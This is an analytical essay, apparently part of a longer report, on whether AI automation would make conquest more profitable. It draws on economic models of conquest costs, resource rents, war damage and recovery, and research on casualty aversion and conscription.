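Full automation would remove most of the obstacles that Brooks described. Machines would not emigrate or do careless work to spite an occupier, and a conqueror with its own AI systems would not need local engineers to repair them. But before losing a data center, a government could still delete the AI models stored there or copy them abroad, much as Kuwait's banks moved their deposits. Chips and parts would still come from many countries, so an invader would capture only part of the production chain.

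Automation would also remove the reason Liberman gives for an occupier to keep the population at work. An occupier that needs workers has an economic motive to feed them, even if it treats them badly. One that wants only the ore under a town has no such motive and may find it cheaper to drive the inhabitants out.

### Why the United States has not seized the Gulf's oil

The difficulty of exploiting skilled people cannot explain why powerful countries leave oil fields alone, since oil cannot emigrate and a few thousand workers can pump enormous quantities of it. To explain this restraint, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz argue in their 2021 article "Crude Calculations" that a conqueror's own productivity matters as much as the kind of wealth it hopes to seize.

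Productivity has opposite effects on the cost of conquest. A rich country's soldiers have better weapons and training, so it needs fewer of them. But each of those people, and each machine they use, could have earned more at home. Coe and Markowitz combine the two effects in a formula:

cost of conquest = a × R / m

Here a is what each worker or machine would earn in civilian use, R is the military force the conquest requires, and m is military prowess, the force each worker or machine supplies in war. The state therefore has to divert R / m workers or machines, which would otherwise have produced a × R / m.

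Suppose a conquest requires 1,000 units of force. A poor country whose soldiers supply one unit each must send 1,000 people. If each would earn $5,000 a year at home, the cost in lost earnings is $5 million a year. A rich country whose soldiers supply five units each needs to send only 200 people, but if each would earn $35,000 a year at home, the cost is $7 million a year. The rich country pays more for the same conquest, even though its army is stronger.

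Coe and Markowitz found roughly those proportions for the United States in 2003 and Iraq in 1990. To seize the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf, the United States would have needed about one-fifth as much labor as Iraq, at about seven times the cost per person. They calculated the totals from cost analyses of comparable wars.

| | Iraq, 1990 | United States, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $123 billion | $198 billion |
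| Benefit per year | $159 billion | $82 billion |
| Profit or loss | $36 billion profit | $116 billion loss |

Productivity does not explain the whole difference, because the estimated benefit was $159 billion for Iraq and only $82 billion for the United States. Iraq would have lost money with the American benefit, but the United States would have lost money even with Iraq's. The finding that conquest was unprofitable for the richer country is therefore more secure than the finding that it was profitable for the poorer one. The estimates are bounds, not forecasts, and Iraq never collected its profit because it soon lost Kuwait.

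Coe and Markowitz attribute the decline of conquest to research spending. Since at least 1950, countries have spent most of their innovation investment on civilian technology. As a result, what people can earn at home has grown faster than what they can accomplish as soldiers, and conquest has become steadily less profitable for productive countries. The trend would reverse only if military prowess started growing faster than civilian productivity. They think AI would likewise encourage conquest only if it improved armies more than economies.

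### What robot soldiers would save

The American total includes the uncompensated cost of deaths and injuries to soldiers and their families. An army of robots would avoid that cost, leaving about $168 billion a year, still double the benefit of $82 billion. To break even, the United States would have needed to cut its original cost by nearly 60 percent, and uncompensated casualties account for only about 15 percent. Casualties may restrain governments much more than an equal financial cost would, since voters do not weigh them in dollars, but removing them would not have been enough to break even.

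The rest of the saving would have to come from the formula's other terms. If the force required and the benefit stayed the same, prowess would have to double relative to what workers and machines earn at home. That would take about 36 years if prowess grew two percentage points a year faster than those earnings, and seven or eight years if it grew ten points faster. A larger benefit would have the same effect. If the Gulf's oil had been worth twice as much to the United States, the robot army would have come within $4 billion of breaking even.

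The main cost of using a robot as a soldier is the value of the work it could do instead, which falls as robots become more common. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, and so pays for itself in six weeks. It would do about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so using it to patrol a foreign city instead would be very expensive. But once anyone can build another for $30,000, nobody will keep paying $30 an hour for its labor. If it lasts five years, its work costs about 70 cents an hour before electricity and repairs. Robot armies should therefore be expensive while robots are still replacing well-paid people, and become cheap once most work is automated.

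Better fighting machines would help a conqueror only if the defender lacked them. If both sides' machines became ten times as effective, m and R would both rise tenfold, because the attacker would also face a defense ten times as strong. The attacker would still have to divert the same number of machines. New weapons may favor the defender. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that AI lets cheap drones, often assembled from commercial parts, find and destroy tanks, air defenses and ships that cost orders of magnitude more. An invader usually has to bring expensive equipment across a border or an ocean, where the defender can attack it with cheap weapons.

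### Occupation by machines

Holding a country is different from defeating its army because the occupier then faces mostly civilians. American troops entered Baghdad about three weeks after the invasion of Iraq began in 2003, and American forces stayed until 2011. According to the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, many experts considered 20 troops and police per 1,000 residents the minimum for such a campaign. Iraq had roughly 25 million people at the time, so it would have needed 500,000 troops and police. The United States never had more than about 170,000 troops there.

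At $30,000 each, 500,000 robots would cost $15 billion. Military robots would surely be more expensive and wear out faster. If they cost ten times as much and lasted three years, the force would cost $50 billion a year, without the kind of casualties that turned many American voters against the war in Iraq. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many robots it takes to control a hostile city. But it suggests that the labor of occupation, which has made conquest unattractive to rich countries, could become one of the cheaper parts of conquest.

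An occupation needs informers, translators, and clerks to read files and intercepted letters, and a shortage of them limits how closely it can watch the population. AI systems would replace these people too, and could follow the movements and messages of nearly everyone. Liberman made his point about surveillance when computers could store such records but not understand them, so the case for it is stronger now.

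Civilians would have machines too, though. If a small workshop could turn delivery drones into weapons, an occupier would have to control every workshop and inspect every shipment of parts. Opponents could sabotage the chargers of the occupier's robots, jam their radios, or try to break into their software. Unlike human soldiers, identical robots would all share the same flaws. Whether resistance would become easier or harder depends largely on who controls the computers, and an occupier that took over the power grid and the data centers would have a large advantage.

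Automation would probably make occupying conquered territory cheaper relative to the size of the two countries' economies, because civilians' ability to resist is unlikely to grow as fast as the occupier's ability to control them. If both countries have modern machines, the fighting would not necessarily become cheaper by the same measure.

### Whether the prize would grow

Wages now make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. A conqueror can collect part of that income only if the people keep working, as the French did. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all essential work, and finds that the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, converges to zero. All income would then come from property, which an army can seize without anyone's cooperation.

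The profits of conquest depend on which property earns the income. In Restrepo's model, growth comes from expanding computing power, which a country can build itself. A country would have little reason to fight a war for robots worth $30,000 each if it could make the same robots for $30,000. It would have more reason to fight for things nobody can reproduce, such as land, ore deposits and good sites for power plants. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that machines and labor may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. According to a summary of the economist Anton Korinek's talk *The economics of transformative AI*, land was the bottleneck of production for most of history, the Industrial Revolution made people the bottleneck, and AI may reverse this.

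Higher rents on scarce resources are likely but not certain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) works out when rents would rise in an economy where automated goods keep getting cheaper and some resources stay fixed. The answer depends on how quickly people lose interest in more of the automated goods. This is measured by ρ, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If ρ is greater than 1, people spend less of their income on the cheaper goods and bid more for land and other scarce things, so rents rise. If ρ equals 1, rents stay the same, and if it is less than 1, they fall.

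These changes in rent can be large. In the simplest case, where ρ is constant and everyone is alike, a tenfold rise in the productivity of machines multiplies the rent on a fixed resource, relative to the value of the machines' time, by 10^(ρ − 1). This relative rent rises tenfold if ρ is 2 and falls to about a third if ρ is 0.5. Relative rent is what matters for conquest because the cost in Coe and Markowitz's formula also depends on the value of the machines' time.

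Ore and fuel are also inputs to production, so their rents depend on how easily factories can find substitutes. Oil seems most likely to lose value, since cheap solar power would replace much of it, and the Gulf might then be less worth conquering than it was in 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Copper and lithium may gain value for a while, but high prices also encourage people to use less, as expensive city land led to skyscrapers. A conqueror gains only the rent, which is the price of the ore minus the cost of digging it up. If copper sells for $10,000 a ton and costs $7,000 to mine, an invader who seizes the mine saves $3,000 a ton compared with buying the copper.

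Some evidence suggests that countries whose income comes from land fight more over it. In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) measured how much states depended on land rents over two hundred years. They report that this dependence predicted competition for territory across 160 regression models, in democracies as well as autocracies. They argue that large conquests have declined because fewer and fewer states live off their land.

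Automation would partly undo that change if it made resource rents a large share of income everywhere, but the study cannot show how far. Its land-dependent states were mostly agrarian, often with landowning elites who wanted more land of the same kind and had few other ways of getting rich. The owners of an automated economy could put their machines to many other uses. The regressions do support the narrower worry that democracy alone would not cancel the incentive for conquest.

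### One technology for the factory and the army

Coe and Markowitz's reassuring forecast depends on the premise that most innovation is civilian. AI makes this premise harder to apply because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main cloud computing program runs on the commercial infrastructure that also serves banks and ride-hailing apps. Several news organizations reported that the American military used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the 2026 strikes on Iran. Spending to improve such a model counts as civilian research but can also strengthen an army.

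The civilian share of research therefore no longer shows whether productivity or prowess is growing faster. Prowess is not necessarily growing faster, because a general-purpose technology can raise both and leave the profits of conquest unchanged. Jet engines, satellites and microchips also had both civilian and military uses in the decades that Coe and Markowitz studied, and in their comparison the United States still had only about five times Iraq's prowess but seven times its labor cost.

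Automation may bring larger gains in war than in the civilian economy. Human soldiers take years to train, need food and sleep, and cannot fly an aircraft through turns that would make them pass out. Military uses may also need less advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* notes that a small specialized model that makes a drone more likely to hit its target can matter more strategically than a far more powerful general model in civilian use. A country could therefore improve its weapons quickly, before it can automate the hardest civilian jobs, such as plumbing or nursing.

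However, factories can try out a new method thousands of times a day, while armies in peacetime have few chances to learn what works against an enemy who adapts. Defenders also copy successful weapons, often within months, so attackers need more force. The forecast is therefore best read as a testable condition. Conquest becomes more attractive if AI systems improve an army's ability to take and hold ground more than they improve the productivity of the economy behind it, regardless of how the research budget is labeled.

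### People become cheap and resources can be stolen

"AGI and war", a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automation would bring conquest back. The economist Garett Jones had suggested that superintelligent AI need not be dangerous to humanity, since powerful countries today do not destroy weak ones. The post replies that powerful countries hold back because most of the value in an economy now comes from people, who are hard to control by force and easy to trade with. Once AI can do their work, a person's labor is worth no more than the cost of running an AI that does the same job. People then live off their property, which is much easier to steal than labor.

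The post uses the United States and Mexico as an example. Today, occupying Mexico would destroy most of what makes it valuable and deprive the United States of a major trading partner. After automation, the post argues, the United States could take Mexico's resources, kill its population, and replace them with copies of American AI systems. Trade would hardly suffer, because the copies would produce what the Mexicans had produced.

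The argument is right about what protects many countries now, but it leaves out the losses an attacker would suffer even if it won. Mexico would have its own machines and could fight with them. The post also treats high resource prices as certain, although they depend on the conditions above. Even if Mexico were easy to defeat and resource prices were high, a country with fast-growing industry might have a better use for its machines.

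Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the leading country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Robots that build more robots could make growth accelerate, and the essay estimates that the stock of machines and factories might double in about a year. Most economists do not expect such an acceleration, as the essay acknowledges.

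If automation made output double every year, seizing a neighbor that added 10 percent to a country's economy would be worth only about seven weeks of growth, compared with about three years when growth is 3 percent a year. War would also mean giving up more output, because each robot sent to fight for a year could instead have helped to build another robot. A government that wanted only to be richer would therefore have little reason to invade, but one that wanted to be richer than its rivals might still be tempted, because a 10 percent lead is the same advantage at any rate of growth.

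Growth at home also needs materials. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that whether an embargo could stop a fast-growing country depends on how much manufacturing capacity and raw material it needs to get started. When the best mines at home run out, foreign ones become more valuable. Forethought suggests that a country could instead use unowned resources on the high seas and especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This would reduce the temptation to take a neighbor's territory, but countries could also fight over unclaimed resources, and the winner might be able to keep them permanently.

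The other reply to "AGI and war" is that much of an automated economy is easy to wreck. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning that repairs would take a long time. Kahn explains that an attacker can take a whole center offline by destroying the cooling equipment outside, without hitting the computers. A retreating government could wreck its own factories and data centers, and a rival could strike them from a great distance after they were captured.

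The threat of sabotage protects data centers much better than minerals. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 of Kuwait's oil wells as they left in 1991. Kuwait resumed oil exports, and crews put out the last fire that November. The wells were out of use for months, but only a small part of the oil underground burned. A conqueror with plenty of robots could rebuild a wrecked mine even faster.

The countries most exposed to automated conquest would therefore be those with valuable deposits and few machines to defend them, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt. Its defenders have little modern weaponry and could do little lasting damage to what an invader wanted. Such countries would depend on the norm against conquest and on stronger states willing to enforce it. A rich industrial country would be a much less attractive target, since its defenders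 would have machines as good as the attacker's and its most valuable assets would be the easiest to destroy.

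## The wealth that war destroys

A country can lose heavily from a war even if it keeps its trade and conquers everything it wanted. Missiles can wreck its factories, bridges and homes, kill its civilians and frighten away investors. This destruction is a separate loss from lost trade, which depends on what foreigners buy and sell, and it is separate from the profits of conquest, which depend on what a victor can take. Fear of it could restrain even a government that trades with nobody and doesn't want its neighbors' land.

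### Why richer countries should be more careful

Rich societies have more to lose in a war. Suppose two countries each dispute a province worth $20 billion, and each expects a war to destroy 5 percent of its buildings and machines. The poorer country has $100 billion worth and would lose $5 billion. The richer one has $1 trillion worth and would lose $50 billion, more than twice what the province is worth.

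Rich societies also put a higher money value on each life. Economists infer this value from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one of them in an average year, together they value one life at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million when it decides whether a safer road is worth building. The figure is far lower in poor countries, where people have less money to spend on safety. Ten thousand deaths cost $130 billion at $13 million each, but $5 billion at $500,000 each.

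In the bargaining model, higher losses from war make a deal easier only if they grow faster than the value of the prize. Farmland gains value slowly as cities grow rich, so it should become less worth fighting over. Control of the world's leading industry might gain value as fast as everything else.

### What war does to output and capital

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with data on 60 economies since 1870. They mapped 1,737 battles to find which countries each interstate war reached, and added civil and colonial wars. They rated each war by its casualties (the dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the population where the fighting took place, and followed the economy for years after the war began.

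In a war with casualties of 2 percent of the population, roughly the average, output falls to almost 10 percent below its earlier trend after about four years and takes about 12 years to recover. Prices rise by some 20 percent. The stock of buildings and machines shrinks by just over 4 percent, partly because people stop investing. If capital earns about a third of national income, as it does in many countries, that loss lowers output by little more than 1 percent. The rest of the fall in output comes mainly from disruption, such as power cuts, broken supply chains and absent workers.

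Federle and colleagues' 2024 draft gave a loss of 20 percent. It covered only interstate wars. Casualties in those wars average 3.5 percent of the local population, compared with 0.74 percent in other wars, which probably explains much of the difference. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), writing for the International Monetary Fund, found a loss of about 7 percent after five years. They studied conflicts since 1946, most of them inside states, and included some with as few as 25 deaths in a year.

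The winners of a war also lose output if the fighting takes place on their soil, though less than the losers do. Countries that fight only abroad lose no output on average, perhaps because military spending keeps their factories busy. The United States never counts as a place of fighting in the data, which leave out remote islands such as Hawaii, and its economy grew during both world wars.

A government that expects to fight on someone else's land has little damage at home to fear unless the victim can strike back at a distance. The prospect of damage therefore mostly discourages the likely victim. Leaders may also underestimate the damage, as investors seem to. Share prices in the country where the fighting takes place fall little at first but end up about 20 percent below trend after six years.

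### Whether rich countries fight less deadly wars

If wealth makes governments careful, we might expect richer countries to fight less bloody wars. Gartzke (2023) tested this in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, using data on militarized disputes from 1816 to 2000, interstate wars from 1900 to 2000, and smaller armed conflicts from 1946 to 2000. He measured wealth by GDP per person, or by energy use per person where GDP figures were missing. He allowed for other influences, including democracy, trade, military strength and, in some tests, nuclear weapons.

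Richer countries suffered fewer battle deaths, and so did their opponents, though the reduction for opponents was much smaller. The pattern held with the two world wars included, which should have counted against it. It was weaker in further tests that separated the decision to fight from the number of deaths once fighting began. In one of these tests, wealth had a significant effect only after Gartzke controlled for population. Where the tests covered each side separately, wealth had no significant effect on opponents' deaths.

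The correlation cannot show that leaders feared for their countries' wealth, because other effects of being rich could also lower the death toll. Gartzke's own explanation is that rich countries find it cheaper to buy resources than to seize them, so they fight less over territory and more over other governments' policies, and wars over policy are usually less bloody. Rich armies also use more machines and fewer soldiers, and their doctors save more of the wounded.

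Battle deaths are also weak evidence about whether a war starts. Most of the earlier studies that Gartzke reviews found no significant link between income per person and whether states fight. A 2005 study by Charles Boehmer and David Sobek found that involvement in disputes first rises with income and then falls. They argue that poor states cannot project power far and rich ones have less reason to use force. The fall at higher incomes fits Gartzke's explanation as well as it fits the idea that wealth restrains governments.

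The motives for past wars suggest that the prospect of losing wealth is often too weak a restraint. Federle and colleagues used historical accounts to list about three reasons for each interstate war in their data. They listed nationalism, a category that includes wars of independence and imperialism, for 57 wars, and long-term economic aims, such as control of resources, for 35. A government fighting for national glory may know roughly what the war will cost and go ahead anyway.

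### How fast machines could rebuild

Full automation would change the cost of destruction because machines could build more machines. In a simple model, output is proportional to capital, so a country that loses 20 percent of its capital also loses 20 percent of its output. If the economy then grows at a rate g per year, the time it needs to get back to its earlier size is

t = ln(1 / 0.8) / ln(1 + g)

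At 3 percent growth, this is about 7.5 years. If the economy doubles every year, as in Forethought's scenario, it is about four months.

| Growth per year | Time to regrow after losing 20 percent | Time to regrow after losing 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 10 percent | 2.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 30 percent | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 100 percent | 4 months | 1 year |

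A government that cares mainly about how well its people live would have much less reason to fear a four-month delay than a 7.5-year one. By this reasoning, fast growth removes most of the restraint on war.

A government that compares itself with a rival would see the loss differently. Suppose two countries start with 100 units of capital each, and a war destroys 20 units in one of them and none in the other. If both then double their capital every year, they have 160 and 200 units after one year and 320 and 400 after two. The damaged country stays about four months behind.

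Four months may be enough to decide a contest if weapons improve as fast as the economy grows. One side's newest drones might get through defenses that stop everything the other side has. The fear of falling behind could restrain a government about as strongly as the fear of ruin does today. But it could also tempt a government to strike first, since damaging its rival would give it a lasting lead.

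Today's economies can catch up after a war, which the simple model leaves out. The surviving workers have too few machines, so each new machine is very productive and attracts investment. Balima and colleagues cite Germany and Japan after 1945 as examples of fast rebuilding. In a fully automated economy the machines are also the workforce, so this effect would be weaker. Some of it would remain, because each surviving machine would have more land, ore and energy to work with.

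The model also assumes that an attacker destroys a random fifth of everything. A competent attacker would target whatever takes longest to replace, such as a chip factory or large grid transformers. If losing one plant stopped growth for a year while an equally large rival doubled, the damaged country would end up half the rival's size, even if the plant made up less than 1 percent of its own capital. Spare plants and stockpiles would reduce this danger, as they would with imports.

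Fear can also delay rebuilding. Balima and colleagues find that even when peace lasts, countries recover only about half of their lost output within five years after a conflict ends. Employment picks up but investment stays weak, and they give continuing uncertainty as a likely reason. Investors have reason to be cautious, since about 40 percent of conflicts restart within five years. Robots would not make private owners less afraid of another war, but a state that owned the robots could use them to rebuild anyway.

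### Who would own what war destroys

The restraint also depends on who bears the loss. Today many people share it, because workers lose their pay when a bomb destroys their steelworks. Under full automation, the loss would fall on whoever owned the machines.

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* compares the risks and rewards of war for the leader who decides whether to fight with those for the country as a whole, and calls the difference political bias. In its model, some payment from one country to the other will always prevent war if neither side is biased and both can rely on treaties, but no payment can if the bias is strong enough.

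The government of the country with $1 trillion of capital might consider a war that would destroy $50 billion of it and capture mines worth $20 billion. If 10 million citizens own the capital equally and share the mines equally, each would lose $5,000 and gain $2,000, so almost everyone would have a reason to object. If 1,000 families own everything, each would lose $50 million and gain $20 million. They would also have a reason to object, and they could organize more easily than 10 million people, but the rest of the population would have no capital to lose.

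The incentive to avoid war reverses when the gains and losses go to different people. Suppose the ruler has a friend who owns 1 percent of the capital and would receive half the mines. The friend would lose $500 million and gain $10 billion. A ruler who listens mainly to this friend could want a war that costs the country $30 billion more than it brings in.

If the state owns the machines, the treasury bears the loss when war destroys them. That loss matters to the ruler only if it reduces spending on things the ruler wants, such as the army, and the ruler may be able to shift it to citizens by cutting their payments. Under state ownership, how much this loss deters war depends heavily on how much control citizens have over the budget.

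How much the risk of losing wealth discourages war also depends on where owners keep that wealth. A family with most of its money in foreign companies loses little when factories at home burn. But if it owns factories in the rival country, it has a reason to oppose bombing them. Investment between two rivals should therefore strengthen this restraint, while investment in neutral countries should weaken it, much as trade with neutrals does.

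An experiment in Israel suggests that even a small financial stake can change how people vote. Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, recruited Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the 2015 election and randomly assigned 1,345 of them to a control group or to groups that received $50 or $100 in assets. The assets followed Israeli or Palestinian share prices, and participants could trade them every week. Participants gave their political views in separate surveys so that they would not connect the questions with the assets.

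In the control group, 25 percent voted for parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians. Among those who received assets, the share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. The effect was at least as strong among people who no longer held their assets on election day, so they were not simply voting to protect their money. Following the market seems to have made them think more about what conflict costs the economy. Some of the effect on voting intentions lasted a year.

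The experiment offers some support for giving every citizen shares in an automated economy, but it covered one unusual conflict and did not test a decision to start a war. Participants had a reason to watch prices because they traded every week, while people who received automatic payments from a national fund might pay no attention to what it owned.

### The people who live there

Civilians could still die in a war between machines, especially if they lived near power stations, ports and data centers. The estimated economic cost of their deaths would depend on the method. Glick and Taylor valued the dead of the First World War by the earnings they would have had. By that measure, a death would cost nothing once nobody earned a wage, and a government that thought of its people only as workers might reach the same conclusion.

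People do not value their own lives by their wages. Retired people pay for heart surgery, and they would still do so if nobody worked. If automation made everyone rich through capital, people would pay more for safety, and the monetary value of a life, measured that way, would rise. People who owned nothing could pay nothing, but their lives would matter as much to them as before.

Survivors also suffer losses that rebuilding cannot repair. In surveys of people aged 50 and older in 41 countries, Balima and colleagues found that those who had lived through more years of conflict had worse physical and mental health and scored lower on tests of memory and arithmetic.

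As rebuilding became cheaper, these human losses would make up a larger share of a war's cost. If a war destroys $50 billion of capital and kills 10,000 civilians, valued at $13 million each, the deaths account for about 72 percent of the total. If the physical damage cost 90 percent less, they would account for about 96 percent. The restraint would then depend almost entirely on whether the people who decide on war care about those deaths.

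## Fear of losing soldiers

Governments have long had a practical reason to care about the deaths of their soldiers, because the families of the dead can turn against the leaders who sent them. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people who would have to do the fighting themselves will hesitate to agree to a war. Political scientists call the modern version of this idea casualty aversion, meaning that support for a war falls as a country's own soldiers die or as people come to expect their deaths. This restraint on war depends on people more directly than any other, since a fully automated army would have no soldiers to lose.

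### How deaths restrain leaders

When soldiers die, some of the people who hear about it turn against the war, and politicians who want to stay in office notice. Casualty aversion prevents wars only if leaders expect this reaction and act on it beforehand. In October 1993, eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. Within days, President Bill Clinton announced that American troops would leave by the following spring. That spring, the United States stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide.

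General Hugh Shelton, Clinton's last chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed the Dover test, named after the Air Force base where the military brings home its dead. Under this test, leaders should ask before using force whether the public is ready to see the coffins arrive. History News Network reports a survey in which 78 percent of American officers, and almost as many civilian leaders, agreed that the public will rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. They probably underestimated the public's tolerance, because when the same project asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in several hypothetical missions, ordinary people gave higher numbers on average than officers did. Fear of casualties may therefore restrain leaders more than voters require.

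Fear of losing soldiers can also mislead an enemy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein insisted that Americans could never accept ten thousand dead in one battle, and he refused to leave Kuwait. Heavier expected losses widen the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, but they also make it harder for an enemy to judge how much a government will endure. Enemies of a country with a robot army would have less reason to hope that a few thousand deaths would make it quit. Automation could therefore prevent some wars that begin with this mistake, even as it made others easier to start.

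### How support falls as losses grow

In a 1971 article, the political scientist John Mueller compared polls taken during the wars in Korea and Vietnam with the number of American casualties at the time of each poll. His casualties include the wounded. A teaching page, Janda's *Mueller*, reprints the main results. The best fit for Korea, using 25 poll results, was

support (%) = 114.46 − 14.89 × log₁₀(casualties)

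For Vietnam, with 22 poll results, the numbers were 121.68 and 15.76. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold.

| American casualties so far | Predicted support, Korea | Predicted support, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 43% |

American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as much when casualties rose from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000. Mueller argues that people with doubts abandon a war early, leaving committed supporters who are much harder to move. Although American losses mounted within months in Korea and over years in Vietnam, the equations relating support to casualties are almost the same for both wars.

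The good fit does not prove that casualties caused the whole decline. Mueller acknowledged that anything that keeps rising during a war, including its length, will match falling support fairly well. The logarithm of casualties matched the decline best, especially in Korea, and was the only measure that made the two wars look alike.

The curve does not apply equally to every war. Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq* quotes Mueller's later finding that support fell much faster in Iraq. By early 2005, after about 1,500 combat deaths, more than half of Americans thought the war was a mistake. In Vietnam, that took nearly 20,000 deaths. Mueller thought the public saw less at stake in Iraq, so each death seemed harder to justify.

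### Whether voters care more about winning

Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) argued in *Success Matters* that Americans tolerate losses when they think a war is right and expect to win it. Each belief strengthens the other, but the expectation of success matters most. This challenged the idea that deaths alone drive opinion. In Iraq, rising casualties did not always reduce support.

Vietnam gives some support to this view. More than 10,000 Americans had died before the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968, yet a clear majority of Americans polled still favored continuing or escalating the war. The media portrayed Tet as a major defeat. Gelpi and Feaver, cited by History News Network, estimate that the effect of casualties on support for the war tripled after Tet. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) used rare surveys that had asked Americans about the chances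 of victory in Korea and Vietnam, and also found that the prospect of victory affected support.

Critics have questioned whether optimism about a war produces support for it. People who like a war, or the president fighting it, tend to say that it is going well, so their optimism may partly result from their support. The two accounts are also more compatible than the debate suggests. Deaths reduce support for a war, but voters will accept more of them if they expect to win.

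If that is right, a hopeless war would still be unpopular after automation, but less so. Voters could see the loss of ten thousand robots as a sign of failure and might resent the waste, but no family would have lost a soldier for nothing.

### Which communities bear the losses

Some towns lose many soldiers and others lose none, which national totals don't show. In *Invisible Inequality*, Kriner and Shen matched more than 500,000 American combat casualties since the Second World War to the soldiers' home communities. According to the University of Minnesota, household incomes in the quarter of communities with the most casualties were almost the same as incomes elsewhere in the Second World War. In today's dollars, they were $5,000 lower in the Korean War, $8,200 lower in Vietnam, and more than $11,000 lower in Iraq and Afghanistan.

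More than half of all US counties had suffered no deaths in the Iraq war when Boston University described the research, while 13 percent had lost more than three people per 100,000 residents. Kriner suggests that this uneven distribution of deaths helps explain why democracy did so little to restrain a long and costly war.

In a telephone survey, researchers told Americans how many casualties the country had suffered in recent wars and asked how many would be acceptable in a hypothetical war with Iran. The average answer was 28,206, but it was 16,923 among people who also learned about the gap between rich and poor communities, Boston University reports. Such averages are crude because a few very large answers can shift them a great deal, but the difference suggests that voters object to unfair losses as well as large ones.

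The United States is therefore already partway to fighting wars that most voters do not feel. Automation would complete the change by sparing the poorer towns too. This would be a great benefit to them, but it would also end opposition to a war in the places where such opposition is now most likely to begin.

### What conscription changes

A draft spreads the risk more widely, which might make a country more careful. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) tested this with a survey experiment that varied whether an imagined war would involve conscription. Support for the war was lower with a draft, and this result held in several settings, according to a passage quoted in The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011). Horowitz and Levendusky attribute the drop to self-interest.

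The effect of a draft on support for war can depend on party loyalty. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen (2016) asked Americans about defending South Korea. Democrats were less supportive when told the draft would return, though the drop was smaller when they were told it would make the sacrifice more equal. Neither piece of information changed Republicans' support.

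Politicians also respond to risks to their own families. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had draft-age daughters during the wars of the twentieth century. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Because a child's sex is close to random, this is unusually strong evidence that personal risk affects how politicians vote. But the votes concerned conscription, and a legislator could oppose a draft while still wanting the war.

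The effect is much harder to find in what countries do. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) examined 177 states from 1816 to 2011 and found that those with conscription were no less likely, and if anything more likely, to start militarized disputes. One reason may be that a draft reaches fewer people than it seems to. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. During the Vietnam War, more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service, and the exemptions favored families with more political influence.

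Margulies's comparison of conscript and volunteer armies is weaker evidence against casualty aversion than it first appears. States in dangerous neighborhoods are more likely to have both drafts and wars, which could hide a restraining effect of the draft. Margulies controls for some signs of threat, but this cannot remove the problem. All the armies he compares also have human soldiers. A volunteer's death still hurts a government, so the small difference between conscript and volunteer armies is little evidence about an army with no soldiers to lose.

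Conscription might also affect how a government fights. In a 2005 study, Joseph Vasquez found that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than those with volunteer armies, which he took as a sign that their leaders were more careful with draftees' lives. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) are more skeptical of conscript armies, which may be too large and poorly trained to fight as well as professional ones. Margulies counts studies with results in every direction, so the evidence on casualties is inconclusive.

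If a war is unpopular enough, people stop volunteering to fight, which restrains governments that don't use conscription. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this the enlistment veto and doubts that the United States could have fought in Vietnam as it did without the draft. Robots would have to serve, as conscripts do, but using them would not anger parents the way a draft does.

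### Spending money instead of lives

Rich democracies have long been replacing soldiers with equipment. In his 2014 book Democratic Militarism, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that this makes them more willing to fight small wars, because voters approve of wars that other people pay for. Taxes pay for the equipment, and rich people pay a large share of taxes.

Suppose a war would cost $100 billion and bring each of 100 million taxpayers benefits worth $600. The average taxpayer pays $1,000 for $600 in benefits, so the country loses $40 billion. But if the rich pay most of the tax, a middle-income voter might pay only $300 and come out $300 ahead. A majority could then vote for a war that makes the country poorer. If the same war needed ordinary voters' children as infantry, most of those voters would probably reject it.

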